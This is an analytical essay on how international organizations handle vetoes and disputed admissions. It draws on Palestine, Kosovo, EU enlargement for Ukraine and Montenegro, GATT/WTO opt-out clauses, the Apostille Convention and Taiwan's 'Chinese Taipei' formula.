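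Palestine's case depended on the first condition. In April 2024 twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted to recommend its admission, Britain and Switzerland abstained, and the United States vetoed the recommendation. The American delegate said there were unresolved questions about whether Palestine met the criteria for a state, and referred to the power in Gaza of Hamas, the armed Islamist movement. He also said Palestinian statehood should come through direct negotiations with Israel.

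The first reason clearly falls within Article 4, because a state needs a government and the Palestinian Authority did not control Gaza. The second is harder to place under Article 4, because negotiations might settle who governs which territory, but the Charter does not make one state's existence depend on another's agreement. American laws from the 1990s restrict funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member, which gave the United States a practical reason to avoid the question. An outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted, and under the 1948 opinion the United States needed only one valid reason that it held in good faith.

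In May 2024 the Assembly declared by 143 votes to 9, with 25 abstentions, that Palestine met the conditions for membership, and asked the Council to reconsider. It also gave Palestine additional rights, such as proposing agenda items, but not a vote. Under the 1950 opinion, the Assembly could not admit Palestine without the Council's recommendation, and its judgment that Palestine qualified did not legally bind the one Council member that had voted against admission.

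### What a duty to give reasons could change

Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council. The Assembly invites the state that cast the veto to explain its vote but cannot force it to. A stricter rule would require any member that blocks an applicant to name the condition the applicant fails and the facts that show it.

Such a rule would stop members from keeping their reasons to themselves, which worked well for the United States while it blocked Iran at the WTO. The applicant would also know what the objection was and could respond to it. If a member objects because of a border dispute, for example, the applicant can settle the dispute and ask the member to drop its objection, as happened between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Others could use the recorded reasons to compare how a member treats different applicants. Governments would also reduce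 some demands, because they would have to describe them in terms the organization recognises. Georgia gave up its request for officers at the Russian border partly for this reason.

The rule constrains members less when the admission criteria are vague. Suppose a member wants to block an applicant over an unrelated grievance and needs a plausible official reason. If each of five vague conditions independently has a 30% chance of providing one, the chance that at least one will do so is 83%. If the conditions are precise enough that each has only a 5% chance, the figure falls to 23%. These numbers are invented, but a duty to give reasons probably does little to prevent such votes in an organization whose test is whether a state is peace-loving.

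A duty to give reasons may also lead a government to hide its real demand. A government that may not state its demand in the meeting can still make it to the applicant in private, which makes it harder for other members to judge whether the demand is reasonable or to help meet it. The Soviet Union's open offers to trade candidates broke the court's rule, but everyone could learn from them what would end the deadlock.

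Someone must also be able to reject a bad reason. In the Security Council, the members would have to do this, including the one whose veto is in question. An outside panel could be more impartial, but its finding would change the result only if the rules let the admission go ahead despite the objection.

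## Voting thresholds and what they change

A majority vote lets an organization admit an applicant over one member's objection, so nobody has to judge whether the objection is a good one. Kosovo's applications show how much this helps, because Kosovo has faced the same dispute in organizations with different voting rules. It declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and Serbia still regards it as a Serbian province. Russia supports Serbia and could veto an application to the UN, so Kosovo has applied to organizations in which no single state has a veto.

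### One applicant, several voting rules

| Organization | Votes needed for admission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMF and World Bank, 2009 | More than half of the votes cast, weighted by members' financial shares | Admitted |
| UNESCO, 2015 | Two thirds of the yes and no votes | 92 to 50, with 29 abstentions; not admitted |
| Interpol, 2018 | Two thirds of the yes and no votes | 68 to 51, with 16 abstentions; not admitted |
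| Council of Europe, applied 2022 | Two thirds of all members, or 31 of 46 | Stalled before the final vote |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were the easiest organizations for Kosovo to join because rich countries hold most of the votes. In 2009 the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada had about 44% of the votes in the IMF, and all seven had recognised Kosovo. Russia had less than 3% and Serbia about 0.2%. According to press reports, about a hundred governments were in favour of admitting Kosovo, although only about 60 had recognised it by then. Some governments were evidently willing to let Kosovo borrow money without accepting that it was a state.

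UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, gives every member one vote. Serbia campaigned against Kosovo's admission on the issue of heritage protection, which is part of the agency's remit. Four medieval Serbian Orthodox monuments in Kosovo are on UNESCO's World Heritage List, and ethnic Albanian rioters had damaged dozens of churches in March 2004. Serbia argued that Kosovo could not be trusted with these sites. Kosovo replied that membership would bind it to protect them. UNESCO's Executive Board recommended admission in October 2015 by 27 votes to 14, with 14 abstentions, but the full membership rejected it the next month.

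Under a two-thirds rule, the yes votes must be at least double the no votes. With 50 governments against it, Kosovo needed 100 in favour, so eight of the abstaining governments would have had to vote yes. Kosovo would also have been admitted if four opponents had abstained. The often cited shortfall of three votes applies only if three opponents had switched to yes. Each no vote offsets two yes votes, so Serbia had to persuade only half as many governments as Kosovo did.

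The United States, one of Kosovo's strongest supporters, could not vote on Kosovo's admission. It had stopped paying its UNESCO dues after the agency admitted Palestine in 2011 and lost its vote two years later. Its vote alone would not have changed the result. Under a rule like the WTO's, which requires two thirds of all members, Kosovo would have needed even more votes, 130 from UNESCO's 195 members.

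At Interpol, which passes police alerts between countries, Serbia's main argument was that Kosovo was not a state. This had less to do with the organization's work than the objection at UNESCO. Kosovo's police had to send and receive alerts through the UN mission there, and Kosovo argued that criminals benefited from the lack of direct access. Kosovo won 57% of the yes and no votes, compared with 65% at UNESCO. In the year before the vote, Serbia had also been persuading governments to withdraw their recognition of Kosovo, and by its own count about a dozen had done so by the end of 2018.

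The day after the Interpol vote, Kosovo raised its tariff on goods from Serbia and Bosnia to 100%. The tariff stayed in place for more than a year and held up EU-sponsored talks between Kosovo and Serbia. In a September 2020 deal brokered by the United States, Kosovo agreed not to apply to any international organization for a year, and Serbia agreed to stop its campaign against recognition for the same period. Serbia had no veto at UNESCO or Interpol, but it had organized enough opposition that Kosovo made a concession to reduce it.

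Kosovo would have joined both organizations under a simple majority. A high threshold makes it easier for a state with a grievance to block an applicant by recruiting other states, most of which have no quarrel with the applicant. Some have separatist regions of their own and worry about the precedent. Others may trade their votes, though this is difficult to prove.

### The vote that supporters did not hold

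In the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, enough members supported Kosovo's admission to meet the voting threshold. Kosovo applied in May 2022, two months after the organization expelled Russia. In April 2023, 33 of the 46 governments voted to send the application to the parliamentary assembly for its opinion, two more than the 31 votes required for admission. Seven voted against and five abstained. A year later, the assembly recommended admission by 131 votes to 29, with 11 abstentions.

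The foreign ministers could have voted on Kosovo's admission at their meeting in May 2024, but it was not on the agenda. France and Germany, which both recognise Kosovo, first wanted progress on an association of Serb-majority municipalities. Kosovo had promised to set one up in a 2013 agreement with Serbia. Kosovo's prime minister, Albin Kurti, had long resisted, fearing that the association would become a state within the state. Shortly before the meeting, his foreign minister offered to send a draft statute to the country's constitutional court, but the vote was still not added to the agenda.

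The demand partly related to the Council of Europe's work, which includes minority rights. The assembly had treated the association as a commitment for Kosovo to carry out after joining, but Kosovo's supporters made it closer to a condition for holding the vote. They may have had good reasons. France and Germany were backing the EU's talks between Kosovo and Serbia, and Kosovo would have had less reason to compromise once it was a member. Serbia's president had also suggested that Serbia might leave the organization if Kosovo joined.

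Kosovo needed only two thirds of the votes, but it still could not ignore France and Germany. If they and one other supporter had abstained, its 33 votes would have fallen to 30, one too few. A two-thirds rule requires an applicant to satisfy its least committed supporters rather than its strongest opponent, as unanimity would. Those supporters usually make more moderate demands, but they can also keep an application off the agenda without voting against it, an advantage an opponent lacks.

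### Hungary and Ukraine

The EU has tried to limit vetoes without giving up unanimity on final entry. Its treaties require every member to agree to an accession, but not to the opening or closing of each part of the talks. Unanimity at those steps comes only from each applicant's negotiating framework, as Nikolaos Tzifakis points out in *How to Overcome the Veto?*, written for BiEPAG, a group of Balkan policy researchers.

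Hungary used this practice against Ukraine for about two years. In December 2023 the other leaders agreed to open talks with Ukraine after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that he would not have to support or veto the decision. The day before, the Commission had released about €10 billion in EU funds that it had been withholding from Hungary over concerns about the independence of its courts. The Commission said Hungary had carried out the necessary reforms, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a trade.

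The talks formally opened in June 2024, and Hungary then refused to let Ukraine start on the first cluster of negotiating subjects. Hungary complained about the language and schooling rights of roughly 150,000 ethnic Hungarians in western Ukraine, an issue that falls within the EU's criteria, which include the protection of minorities. Orbán also objected to the cost of Ukrainian membership, to competition from Ukrainian farmers and to the risk of being drawn into the war. These objections to the effects of membership are legitimate too, but Ukraine could not have met most of them through reform. Moldova also had to wait, because the EU was moving the two applicants forward together.

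In autumn 2025, European Council President António Costa tested support for opening negotiating clusters by qualified majority (a supermajority of both states and population). Hungary's refusal was enough to block the change because amending the negotiating framework also requires unanimity. EU officials continued the technical work so that Ukraine and Moldova would be ready if the block ended.

The two-year stall in the talks ended because Hungarian voters replaced their government. Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, and the talks moved forward in June, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement and reforms to feature at the next European Council* (2026). In October, two more clusters could open. By the middle of that month, both applicants were nine chapters away from the final stage, according to headlines in The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement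 without a real strategy* (2026).

The preparatory work probably made that progress faster, but it could not have ended the block. In *How the Commission prepares for windows of opportunity in enlargement*, Kupiainen (2026) calls the opening fragile and argues that administrative innovations cannot solve political problems. Before the election, Magyar himself opposed fast-track membership for Ukraine and promised Hungarians a referendum on it. His government has let the talks proceed, but it can still veto Ukraine's accession when they end.

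### Croatia's eight conditions for Montenegro

Montenegro is the applicant furthest along, and it hopes to close all its chapters soon. In the week of the October 2026 summit, Croatia sent the other members a paper listing eight matters that Montenegro must resolve before it joins. Federalna's *Hrvatska iznijela osam uslova Crnoj Gori koje mora ispuniti* (2026) describes the first six, which all go back to the war of the early 1990s:

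- compensation for the more than 300 Croatian citizens detained at the Morinj camp in Montenegro in 1991 and 1992;
- protection of a memorial plaque at the camp, around which someone has put a metal frame that could hold a cover;
- a new name for the swimming pool in Kotor, which honours a water polo player who Croatia says was a guard at Morinj;
- information about 14 missing Croatian citizens, with access to archives;
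- war crimes prosecutions, including of commanders;
- settlement of property claims by Croatian families, among them 51 from the town of Tivat.

According to Vukadin (2026) in *Hrvatska ispostavila jasnih 8 uvjeta Crnoj Gori za ulazak u EU*, Croatia also wants Montenegro to confirm where their border runs and to return the *Jadran*, the naval sailing ship that the two countries were already quarrelling over in 2024.

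Croatia's list mixes very different demands. The EU has a clear interest in whether an applicant prosecutes war criminals and helps find missing people, and the chapter on courts and fundamental rights would cover both even if Croatia had not raised them. The EU has no such interest in the name of a swimming pool, although the feelings behind that demand are real. Croatian clubs had refused to play there, and in 2025 organizers moved Croatia's matches at a water polo tournament to another town to avoid a boycott. Putting the pool in the same chapter as war crimes makes it harder for other members to support one demand and reject the other.

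Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Plenković* reports that Croatia's prime minister, Andrej Plenković, said he had already presented the eight conditions at a June summit in Montenegro. He then took credit for the removal of two passages from the October summit's conclusions, according to The New Union Post's *Croatia's 8 points derail Montenegro’s EU accession timeline* (2026). The leaders still noted Montenegro's aim of closing its chapters, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación* (2026).

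In its paper, Croatia ties some of the demands to closing two chapters and warns that Montenegro needs to make concrete progress to win broad support in Croatia, including for parliament's ratification of the accession treaty. Majority voting on chapters would prevent Croatia from blocking their closure alone, but its parliament could still refuse to ratify the treaty.

### What the Commission proposed

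The Commission published its plan on 6 October 2026, a week before Croatia's paper, in a communication called "Preparing for a wider Union". The plan would let members decide by qualified majority on opening clusters, closing chapters and other intermediate steps, but would still require unanimity to conclude the process. New members would also have to promise not to veto later applicants over bilateral disputes, according to Republika English's *EU proposes easier enlargement model without bilateral vetoes* (2026).

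The third main element is safeguard clauses in future accession treaties, which would let the EU penalize a new member whose standards slip. Earlier treaties had such clauses for the economy, the internal market and justice, but the EU could activate them only in the first three years. Commission sources told Republika English that the period could now be ten or even fifteen years. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that in the most serious cases the EU could suspend a new member's voting rights in the Council, where national ministers adopt EU laws.

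A no-block pledge in an accession treaty would be stronger than the one Greece gave North Macedonia. An accession treaty is part of EU law, so the EU's Court of Justice could rule on a breach, which it could not do when Slovenia sued Croatia over their separate border agreement. A new member that broke the pledge might also lose its vote if the other members considered the breach a failure of sincere cooperation, which is one of the grounds for the new safeguard.

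A new member could still get around the pledge by giving another reason for its veto, such as the state of the applicant's courts. The pledge would also treat members unequally. Croatia, which joined in 2013 without such a pledge, could keep blocking Montenegro, and Montenegro would eventually enter with fewer rights than Croatia. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, makes a similar objection to the safeguard that could suspend voting rights. The EU can already suspend a member's rights for a serious breach of EU values, but only after all the other leaders agree that the breach exists. He argues that the new clause would subject new members to a version with a wider scope and a lower threshold, contrary to the equality of member states. An accession treaty may only make "adjustments" to the EU treaties, and he also doubts that such a clause counts as one.

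The Commission's proposal is not legally binding (The New Union Post, *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews*, 2026), and EU diplomats told Euronews that governments were unlikely to accept its proposal to require unanimity for fewer decisions (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc*, 2026). On 15 October, national leaders adopted conclusions on enlargement at the European Council (2026). They did not endorse majority voting. According to DTT-NET's *EU leaders task officials with shaping enlargement ‘proposals’* (2026), they repeated that accession depends on each applicant's merits and asked their governments to analyse all parts of the Commission's paper. The New Union Post found no sign in the conclusions of a change in approach.

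Two weeks later the member states began discussing the safeguard clauses, mainly because Montenegro's talks were so far along, according to *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (The New Union Post, 2026). *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (The New Union Post, 2026) reports that an informal Commission document with draft legal texts for the clauses was circulating by 30 October. It is unsurprising that the governments took up the safeguards before majority voting, because the safeguards would restrict states that have no vote yet, while majority voting would take power from the governments that have to approve it.

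### Three tracks instead of one rule

Tzifakis published a more detailed scheme two days before the Commission's paper. He argues that most reform proposals ignore what members are deciding at each step, which can be a political choice about an applicant, a bargain over money and transition periods, or only a check on whether the applicant's laws match the EU's. He proposes a different voting rule for each type of decision. The last column of the table shows how many of today's 27 members could block a step.

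| Track | Subjects | Rule | Who could stop a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional and sovereignty questions | Courts, rights, foreign policy, EU institutions, bilateral disputes | 72% of states with 65% of the population, plus an emergency brake | Eight states, or states with over 35% of the population, or one state using the brake |
| Terms of accession | Farm payments, regional funds, budget | The same majority, without a brake | Eight states, or states with over 35% of the population |
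| Alignment with EU rules | Internal market, competitiveness, environment, transport | The Commission's recommendation passes unless a qualified majority rejects it within 90 days | Fifteen states with 65% of the population, under the ordinary threshold |

On the first two tracks, an applicant would need the support of 20 of the 27 states, so blocking it would take eight. If each member independently had a 5% chance of holding a grudge, the chance of at least one grudge would be 75%, but the chance of at least eight would be less than one in 10,000. In practice, opponents do not act independently, and a determined one can recruit others, as Kosovo found at UNESCO. But Croatia would find it much harder to recruit seven partners inside the EU, where other members can retaliate in many other areas, than Serbia did to recruit 49 at UNESCO.

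Large states would keep more power than small ones. Germany, France and the Netherlands together have about 38% of the EU's population, so those three could stop any step on the first two tracks. European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026), citing Politico, names the same three governments as opposing rapid enlargement. Hungary has about 2% of the population and Croatia less than 1%, so the states with the least influence elsewhere in the EU would give up the most under the reform.

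Qualified majority voting on steps within accession talks would not yet help Kosovo, which applied to join the EU in December 2022 but is not in talks, because opening them would still require unanimity. Five members (Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain) do not recognise Kosovo. Once talks were open, these five could not block a step on their own, since they have about 19% of the EU's population and are three states short of the eight needed.

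On the third track, silence counts as consent. Under this 90-day rule, delay would help the applicant, and its opponents would have to organize a majority against it. Today an opponent can delay an applicant by asking for more time, as the United States did with Iran at the WTO. Tzifakis would require the 72% majority instead if the applicant is to be excused from part of the EU's rules, even temporarily, because other members would then have something to lose. The EU already uses the 90-day procedure, but only in certain cases where an applicant has stalled or gone backwards.

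Members could adopt all of this without changing the treaties, by making a unanimous decision and then adopting new negotiating frameworks. Unanimity means that every government that now benefits from its veto would have to agree. Tzifakis thinks they might, because each would keep a veto over the subjects that matter most to it.

### What a brake would stop

An emergency brake lets an outvoted member stop a decision that it says affects a vital interest. In Tzifakis's version, the member would have to cite "vital and stated reasons of national policy", a phrase from the EU's rules on foreign policy. The question would then go to the national leaders, who would decide by consensus, so the objecting member's leader could still block the decision.

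Nearly all the blocks that led to the reform proposals concern subjects on the track where members can use the brake. Six of Croatia's eight demands fall under the chapter on courts and rights, and Croatia also links some of them to the foreign policy chapter. The courts and rights chapter is part of the fundamentals cluster, which also covers Hungary's complaint about minorities in Ukraine and much of Bulgaria's dispute with North Macedonia. That cluster opens first and closes last, and progress on it sets the pace of the whole process. A member that used the brake there could therefore hold up the other clusters too, unless the new frameworks let those clusters proceed separately.

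The brake would still make a difference, because Croatia would have to tell 26 other leaders that the name of a swimming pool was a vital national interest, or drop that demand and keep the stronger ones. A prime minister can leave a chapter-by-chapter block to an ambassador, but would have to defend a brake in person, repeatedly and in front of leaders whose help he needs on other matters. But a government that wants voters to see it fighting may welcome such a meeting, and publicity seldom hurt Orbán's vetoes.

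A brake's effect depends on whether other members honour it. The EU's predecessor had an informal brake from January 1966, after France had boycotted its meetings for half a year to resist majority voting. Under the Luxembourg compromise, members would keep talking when a government said that very important interests were at stake, and France insisted that they continue until everyone agreed. For many years ministers avoided votes even where the treaty allowed them. In May 1982 Britain tried to use the compromise to block an increase in farm prices, but its real aim was to reduce its payments to the common budget, and the others outvoted it. The other members seem to have respected claims of vital interest until a government used one to press a different demand.

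Approval by silence can remove one veto but leave members free to use another, as happened with trade disputes. Before 1995, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the losing state could block it. The WTO reversed the rule, so that a ruling is adopted unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and from 2017 the United States blocked new appointments. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear appeals, so a losing state could again stop a ruling by appealing it.

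In the EU, political pressure might shift to the Commission. If the Commission's recommendations on admission passed automatically, governments would try to influence them before they were issued. Something similar happened with the EU's budget rules, under which fines for excessive deficits take effect unless a qualified majority objects. In 2016 the Commission proposed fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, after several governments had urged leniency.

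### The case for keeping unanimity

A paper from the Robert Schuman Foundation, a French research centre, describes unanimity as "both a shield and a choke point". The first argument for keeping it is the practical one that every member must ratify an accession treaty, so a government that loses each vote along the way can still refuse at the end. The French constitution requires a referendum on an accession treaty unless three fifths of parliament agrees to skip it. A majority vote by ministers in Brussels cannot replace national ratification, and with an early veto the applicant at least learns that a member's consent is missing.

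A late refusal also wastes more work. Suppose membership is worth 100 to an applicant, which must spend 10 on reform at each of five stages. Under unanimity, a member that will never agree stops the applicant after the first stage, when it has spent 10. If the intermediate steps are decided by majority vote, the same member blocks the applicant only at the end, after it has spent 50. But governments change, as Hungary's did. After the first stage the applicant has 40 left to spend, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance that the member relents is above 40%. That threshold is lower if the reforms are worth having even without membership. For an applicant facing a decade of talks, majority voting on the intermediate steps is probably worth the risk.

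Another argument for unanimity is that membership is nearly permanent and brings vetoes over foreign policy and much of the budget. Germany, France and the Netherlands worry that a new member might change governments and then block decisions, as Hungary did under Orbán. They therefore have reason to examine an applicant closely while they can still reject it. This supports unanimity on the final decision, and perhaps on courts and basic rights. It is a much weaker reason for letting one state block a chapter on fisheries or transport.

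Small states also have grievances that larger ones find easy to ignore. Croatia says that Montenegrin courts have not convicted anyone of war crimes on the basis of command responsibility, and 14 families still do not know what happened to their relatives. Other members might have closed the relevant chapter without pressing either point. Under majority voting, Croatia could still raise both, but it would need allies, and it would be more likely to find support on the missing than on the ship. Having to find allies seems a reasonable test of a demand, although a just grievance could fail it.

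The Commission's proposal keeps the final veto, partly because removing it would require a treaty change. Andrew Duff, a former member of the European Parliament, urges the Commission to propose such a change anyway, according to The New Union Post's *EU enlargement decision-making must change to avoid failure* (2026). All 27 members would have to ratify it, including any blocking an applicant at the time.

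## Admitting a state while a dispute continues

Some treaties let two states both belong without having obligations to each other, which reduces the need to override a hostile incumbent's objection. Members can also avoid a disputed question by admitting the applicant under a neutral name, or admit two rivals on the same day. These arrangements leave the dispute unsettled. They work only when the incumbent mainly wants to avoid dealing with the applicant or recognising it, because an incumbent that wants a concession still has reason to block admission.

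### Opting out of trade obligations

A non-application clause lets two members decline to apply a treaty between themselves while both belong to it. The GATT's original text of October 1947 required a unanimous vote for accession, so any member could veto an applicant. Early in 1948 the members lowered the requirement to two thirds and added the agreement's first non-application clause, Article XXXV. According to the WTO's *Article XXXV Non-Application of the Agreement Between Particular Contracting Parties*, they feared that a two-thirds vote could otherwise force a country into a trade agreement without its consent.

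Either side could opt out when the newcomer joined, as long as the two had not begun tariff negotiations with each other. A 1949 ruling held that negotiations began when delegations met and exchanged lists of offers. A member could vote to admit an applicant and still opt out, as Cuba did with several countries in 1951.

Japan's admission in 1955 was the largest test of the clause. Many members feared cheap Japanese imports. In April, Australia's trade and customs minister warned his prime minister that applying the GATT to Japan would mean giving its goods unqualified equal tariff treatment (O'Sullivan (1955), in *Letter From O'Sullivan To Menzies*). Eighteen members negotiated tariffs with Japan that spring, according to the United Nations yearbook, and so gave up the right to opt out. Fourteen of the 33 members opted out, nearly all of those that had not negotiated.

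Japan needed 22 votes to join, and not signing had the same effect as voting no, as Menzies told his ministers in *Submission 484 To Cabinet By Menzies*. Fourteen members opted out of applying the GATT to Japan, leaving only 19 others, so at least three of the fourteen must have voted to admit it. Without the opt-out clause, the fourteen could have kept Japan out by withholding their signatures.

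At least eleven of the fourteen had withdrawn their opt-outs by the end of 1964. Austria followed in 1976 and South Africa in 1985. Some countries first obtained their own terms from Japan. Britain, for example, signed a commercial treaty in 1962 that let it restrict sensitive Japanese imports, and withdrew its opt-out the next year. Japan still had to bargain for equal treatment, but it did so as a member with full rights against the countries that had not opted out.

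Opt-outs can also outlive their purpose. More than thirty former colonies inherited one against Japan from Britain, France or Belgium, and each opt-out stayed in force until the new government cancelled it. Botswana's and Lesotho's were still in force in 1995, probably because nobody had attended to them. Opt-outs that expire unless renewed would avoid this.

Other governments used the clause for disputes that had little to do with trade:

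- India opted out against South Africa in 1948 over its treatment of people of Indian origin, and withdrew in October 1994, after apartheid had ended.
- Egypt opted out against Israel in 1970 and withdrew in January 1980, the year after their peace treaty.
- Pakistan opted out against Bangladesh in December 1972, a year after losing the territory in a war, and withdrew in January 1975.

In each case both states belonged to the GATT throughout, and the opt-out ended after the political quarrel had eased.

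### From the GATT to the WTO

Because of the condition about tariff negotiations, a government that wanted to keep its right to opt out had to stay away from the talks in which members set the applicant's terms. The United States did this with Romania in 1971. In March 1994 the GATT's members decided that a government could negotiate and still keep this right.

Article XIII of the WTO's founding treaty has no such condition. Either the incumbent or the applicant can opt out of applying WTO agreements to the other, but it must notify the other members before they approve the terms of accession. Two existing members can't use the article if a dispute arises later. The GATT had the same limitation, so when the United States wanted to stop applying the agreement to Czechoslovakia in 1951, the other members had to pass a special declaration, which stayed in effect until 1992.

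The United States has been the main user of Article XIII because of its own law. The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 made normal tariffs for most communist countries depend on whether they let their citizens emigrate. WTO members must treat one another's goods equally without conditions, so the United States opted out whenever a country still under that law joined. It opted out with Mongolia, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Vietnam, Moldova and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Candidate Countries for WTO Accession* (2013). Each opt-out ended after Congress exempted the country, which happened about eighteen months after Kyrgyzstan joined and almost two years after Armenia did.

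A government that opts out can't claim the newcomer's tariff cuts or use the WTO's dispute procedure against it. American exporters therefore had reason to press for a quick end to the opt-out against Russia, which joined in August 2012. Congress exempted Russia that December by 365 votes to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. In the same law, Congress pursued its political complaint through sanctions over the death in custody of the Russian lawyer Sergei Magnitsky.

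Low trade reduces the pressure to end an opt-out. Tajikistan joined in 2013, and the United States was still opting out ten years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). American exports to Tajikistan were worth $124 million in 2022, and imports from it about $1 million.

An opt-out also gives an incumbent much less bargaining power than a veto does. Suppose again that membership is worth 100 to an applicant, and that trade with one hostile incumbent accounts for 4 of that. With a veto, the incumbent can demand a concession worth 50. If it can only opt out, the two bargain over the 4, and the incumbent can expect a concession worth 2. Fourteen incumbents that together account for 40 could expect concessions worth 20 in total, which is one reason Japan's position was harder than Tajikistan's.

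The opt-out clause reduces the concessions an incumbent can demand only if the incumbent does not also have a veto. The GATT combined the clause with admission by a two-thirds vote. WTO members now admit applicants by consensus, so an incumbent can choose between opting out and blocking. Turkey opted out when Armenia joined in 2003, although it had kept their shared border closed for a decade. Georgia could have done the same with Russia in 2011, but an opt-out would not have secured the border monitors it wanted.

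### Objecting to a newcomer without keeping it out

The Apostille Convention of 1961 goes further, because accession requires no vote. Under the convention, documents such as birth certificates and court judgments need only one certificate from the issuing country instead of authentication by a foreign consulate. A state joins by sending an instrument of accession to the Netherlands, the treaty's depositary, which notifies the other parties. Each party then has six months to object, and the convention takes effect between the newcomer and every party that did not.

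Kosovo acceded to the Apostille Convention in November 2015, the same month it lost its UNESCO membership vote. The HCCH, the intergovernmental body in The Hague where states drew up the convention, listed 31 states for which it would not take effect with Kosovo. The convention came into force between Kosovo and about 80 other states in July 2016. Poland and Israel withdrew their objections in 2024.

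Most objectors said they did not recognise Kosovo as a state, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention abolishing the requirement of legalisation for foreign public documents*. Austria and Germany accepted Kosovo's right to join but did not trust its documents, a concern tied to the convention's purpose rather than Kosovo's status. Germany offered to reconsider if the documents improved. Both kinds of objection have the same limited effect, so nobody had to decide which objections were legitimate.

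Some governments wanted more than an opt-out. Argentina asked the Netherlands, the depositary, to treat Kosovo's instrument as if it had never arrived, and Georgia wanted the procedure suspended. Both argued that only states can join. In March 2016, the HCCH's governing council took note of the different views and recalled that the depositary passes objections on to all parties. The Netherlands, which recognises Kosovo, had already accepted the instrument. A depositary that did not recognise Kosovo might have refused it, so removing the vote still leaves the depositary some power over admission.

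The objection procedure also protects only existing parties. Brazil and Chile joined the convention a few weeks after Kosovo, so they could not object to its accession. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag tot afschaffing van het vereiste van legalisatie van buitenlandse openbare akten* records that in 2016 they declared that the convention had no effect between them and Kosovo. When the Philippines joined in 2018 and China in 2023, each declared that it would not apply the convention to any party it did not recognise. The trade clauses avoid this problem by giving both sides the right to object.

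A government has little reason to withdraw an objection, because objecting does it little harm. Germany withdrew its objection to Azerbaijan in March 2026, after 21 years, and its 2005 objection to India still stands. Private citizens bear most of the inconvenience. Someone from Kosovo who needs a birth certificate accepted in Spain can't rely on the convention, and Spain has no embassy in Kosovo.

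An objection still does much less damage than a block. India objected to China's accession to the convention in September 2023 without giving a reason, but the convention took effect between China and the other parties that November. By contrast, China's opposition has helped keep India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade.

### Chinese Taipei and the separate customs territory

A neutral name lets governments admit an applicant without agreeing on what it is, as North Macedonia's provisional name did at the UN. Taiwan is the hardest case. It has had its own government since 1949, but China claims it as its territory. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and most UN agencies then excluded Taiwan.

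The GATT offered Taiwan another route because its members did not have to be states. Article XXXIII let a government join on behalf of a "separate customs territory" if the territory had full autonomy over its foreign trade, according to the WTO's *Article XXXIII Accession*. In January 1990 Taiwan applied as the customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, which *GATT Membership for Taiwan* (Qin 1992) describes as the main islands under its control. China called the application "utterly illegal" in a letter that the GATT circulated to members.

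In September 1992 the chairman of the GATT Council announced a compromise. All members had acknowledged the view that there was only one China. They would set up a working party for Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei", but the Council would approve China's terms before Taiwan's. In return, the trade news service SUNS (1992) reported, work on China's application would move forward.

This formula delayed Taiwan's accession. According to Taiwan's government, its bilateral negotiations with 30 countries ran from 1994 to 2000, but China was still negotiating in 2001. Ministers approved China's terms and then Taiwan's at the same conference that November. China became a member on 11 December and Taiwan on 1 January 2002. China had no vote on Taiwan's terms because the members approved them before China's membership began. If they had waited another month, China could have blocked the consensus.

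Neither government opted out under Article XIII, so WTO rules apply between them. But the argument over status continued despite the agreed name, and a dispute about the official titles of Taiwanese government bodies helped delay Taiwan's entry into the WTO's agreement on public procurement until 2009.

A formula of this kind also needs a membership rule that covers more than states. The WHO's constitution opens membership to states and has no category for customs territories. From 2009 to 2016, Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer called "Chinese Taipei", invited each year by the WHO's director-general. The invitations stopped in 2017, after Taiwan had elected a president, Tsai Ing-wen, who did not accept Beijing's version of the one-China principle. China could not have removed Taiwan from the WTO after that election, because Taiwan was a full member there.

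Members can also impose a name that the applicant has not accepted. Taiwan was a founding member of the Asian Development Bank. When China joined in 1986, Taiwan kept its seat, but the bank renamed it "Taipei, China", a name that favoured China's position, without Taiwan's consent. Taiwan stayed away from the next annual meetings and returned under protest in 1988.

### Rivals that join on the same day

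When two rivals are both outside an organization, its members can admit them together. The UN did this with East and West Germany, whose patrons could otherwise have blocked them: the Soviet Union could veto West Germany, and the Western powers could veto East Germany. Neither Germany would have gained a veto of its own by joining first.

West Germany had long claimed to be the only legitimate German state. In December 1972 it signed a treaty with East Germany in which each accepted the other's independence and they agreed to exchange permanent missions instead of embassies. A single Security Council resolution recommended both states for UN membership in June 1973, and the General Assembly admitted them that September.

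The two Koreas took much longer to join because North Korea did not want separate seats, which it said would make the division permanent. Soviet vetoes had kept South Korea out since 1949. The Soviet Union established relations with South Korea in 1990, and in 1991 China told North Korea that it would not veto South Korea's admission. North Korea then applied too, rather than let South Korea join alone. The UN admitted both on 17 September 1991, although they had never signed a peace treaty and did not recognise each other.

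The German and Korean admissions fit the International Court of Justice's 1948 opinion better than the package deal of 1955 did. All four states had applied, and when the votes were held, no permanent member was openly refusing to admit one state in order to force the admission of its rival.

Armenia and Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe together on 25 January 2001, while still in conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan. Admission requires the approval of two thirds of the members, so the first to join would have gained a vote and a platform against its rival, but no veto. Joining together also made each country wait for the other. Observers criticised Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of November 2000, and the Council's ministers did not settle a date for either country until January.

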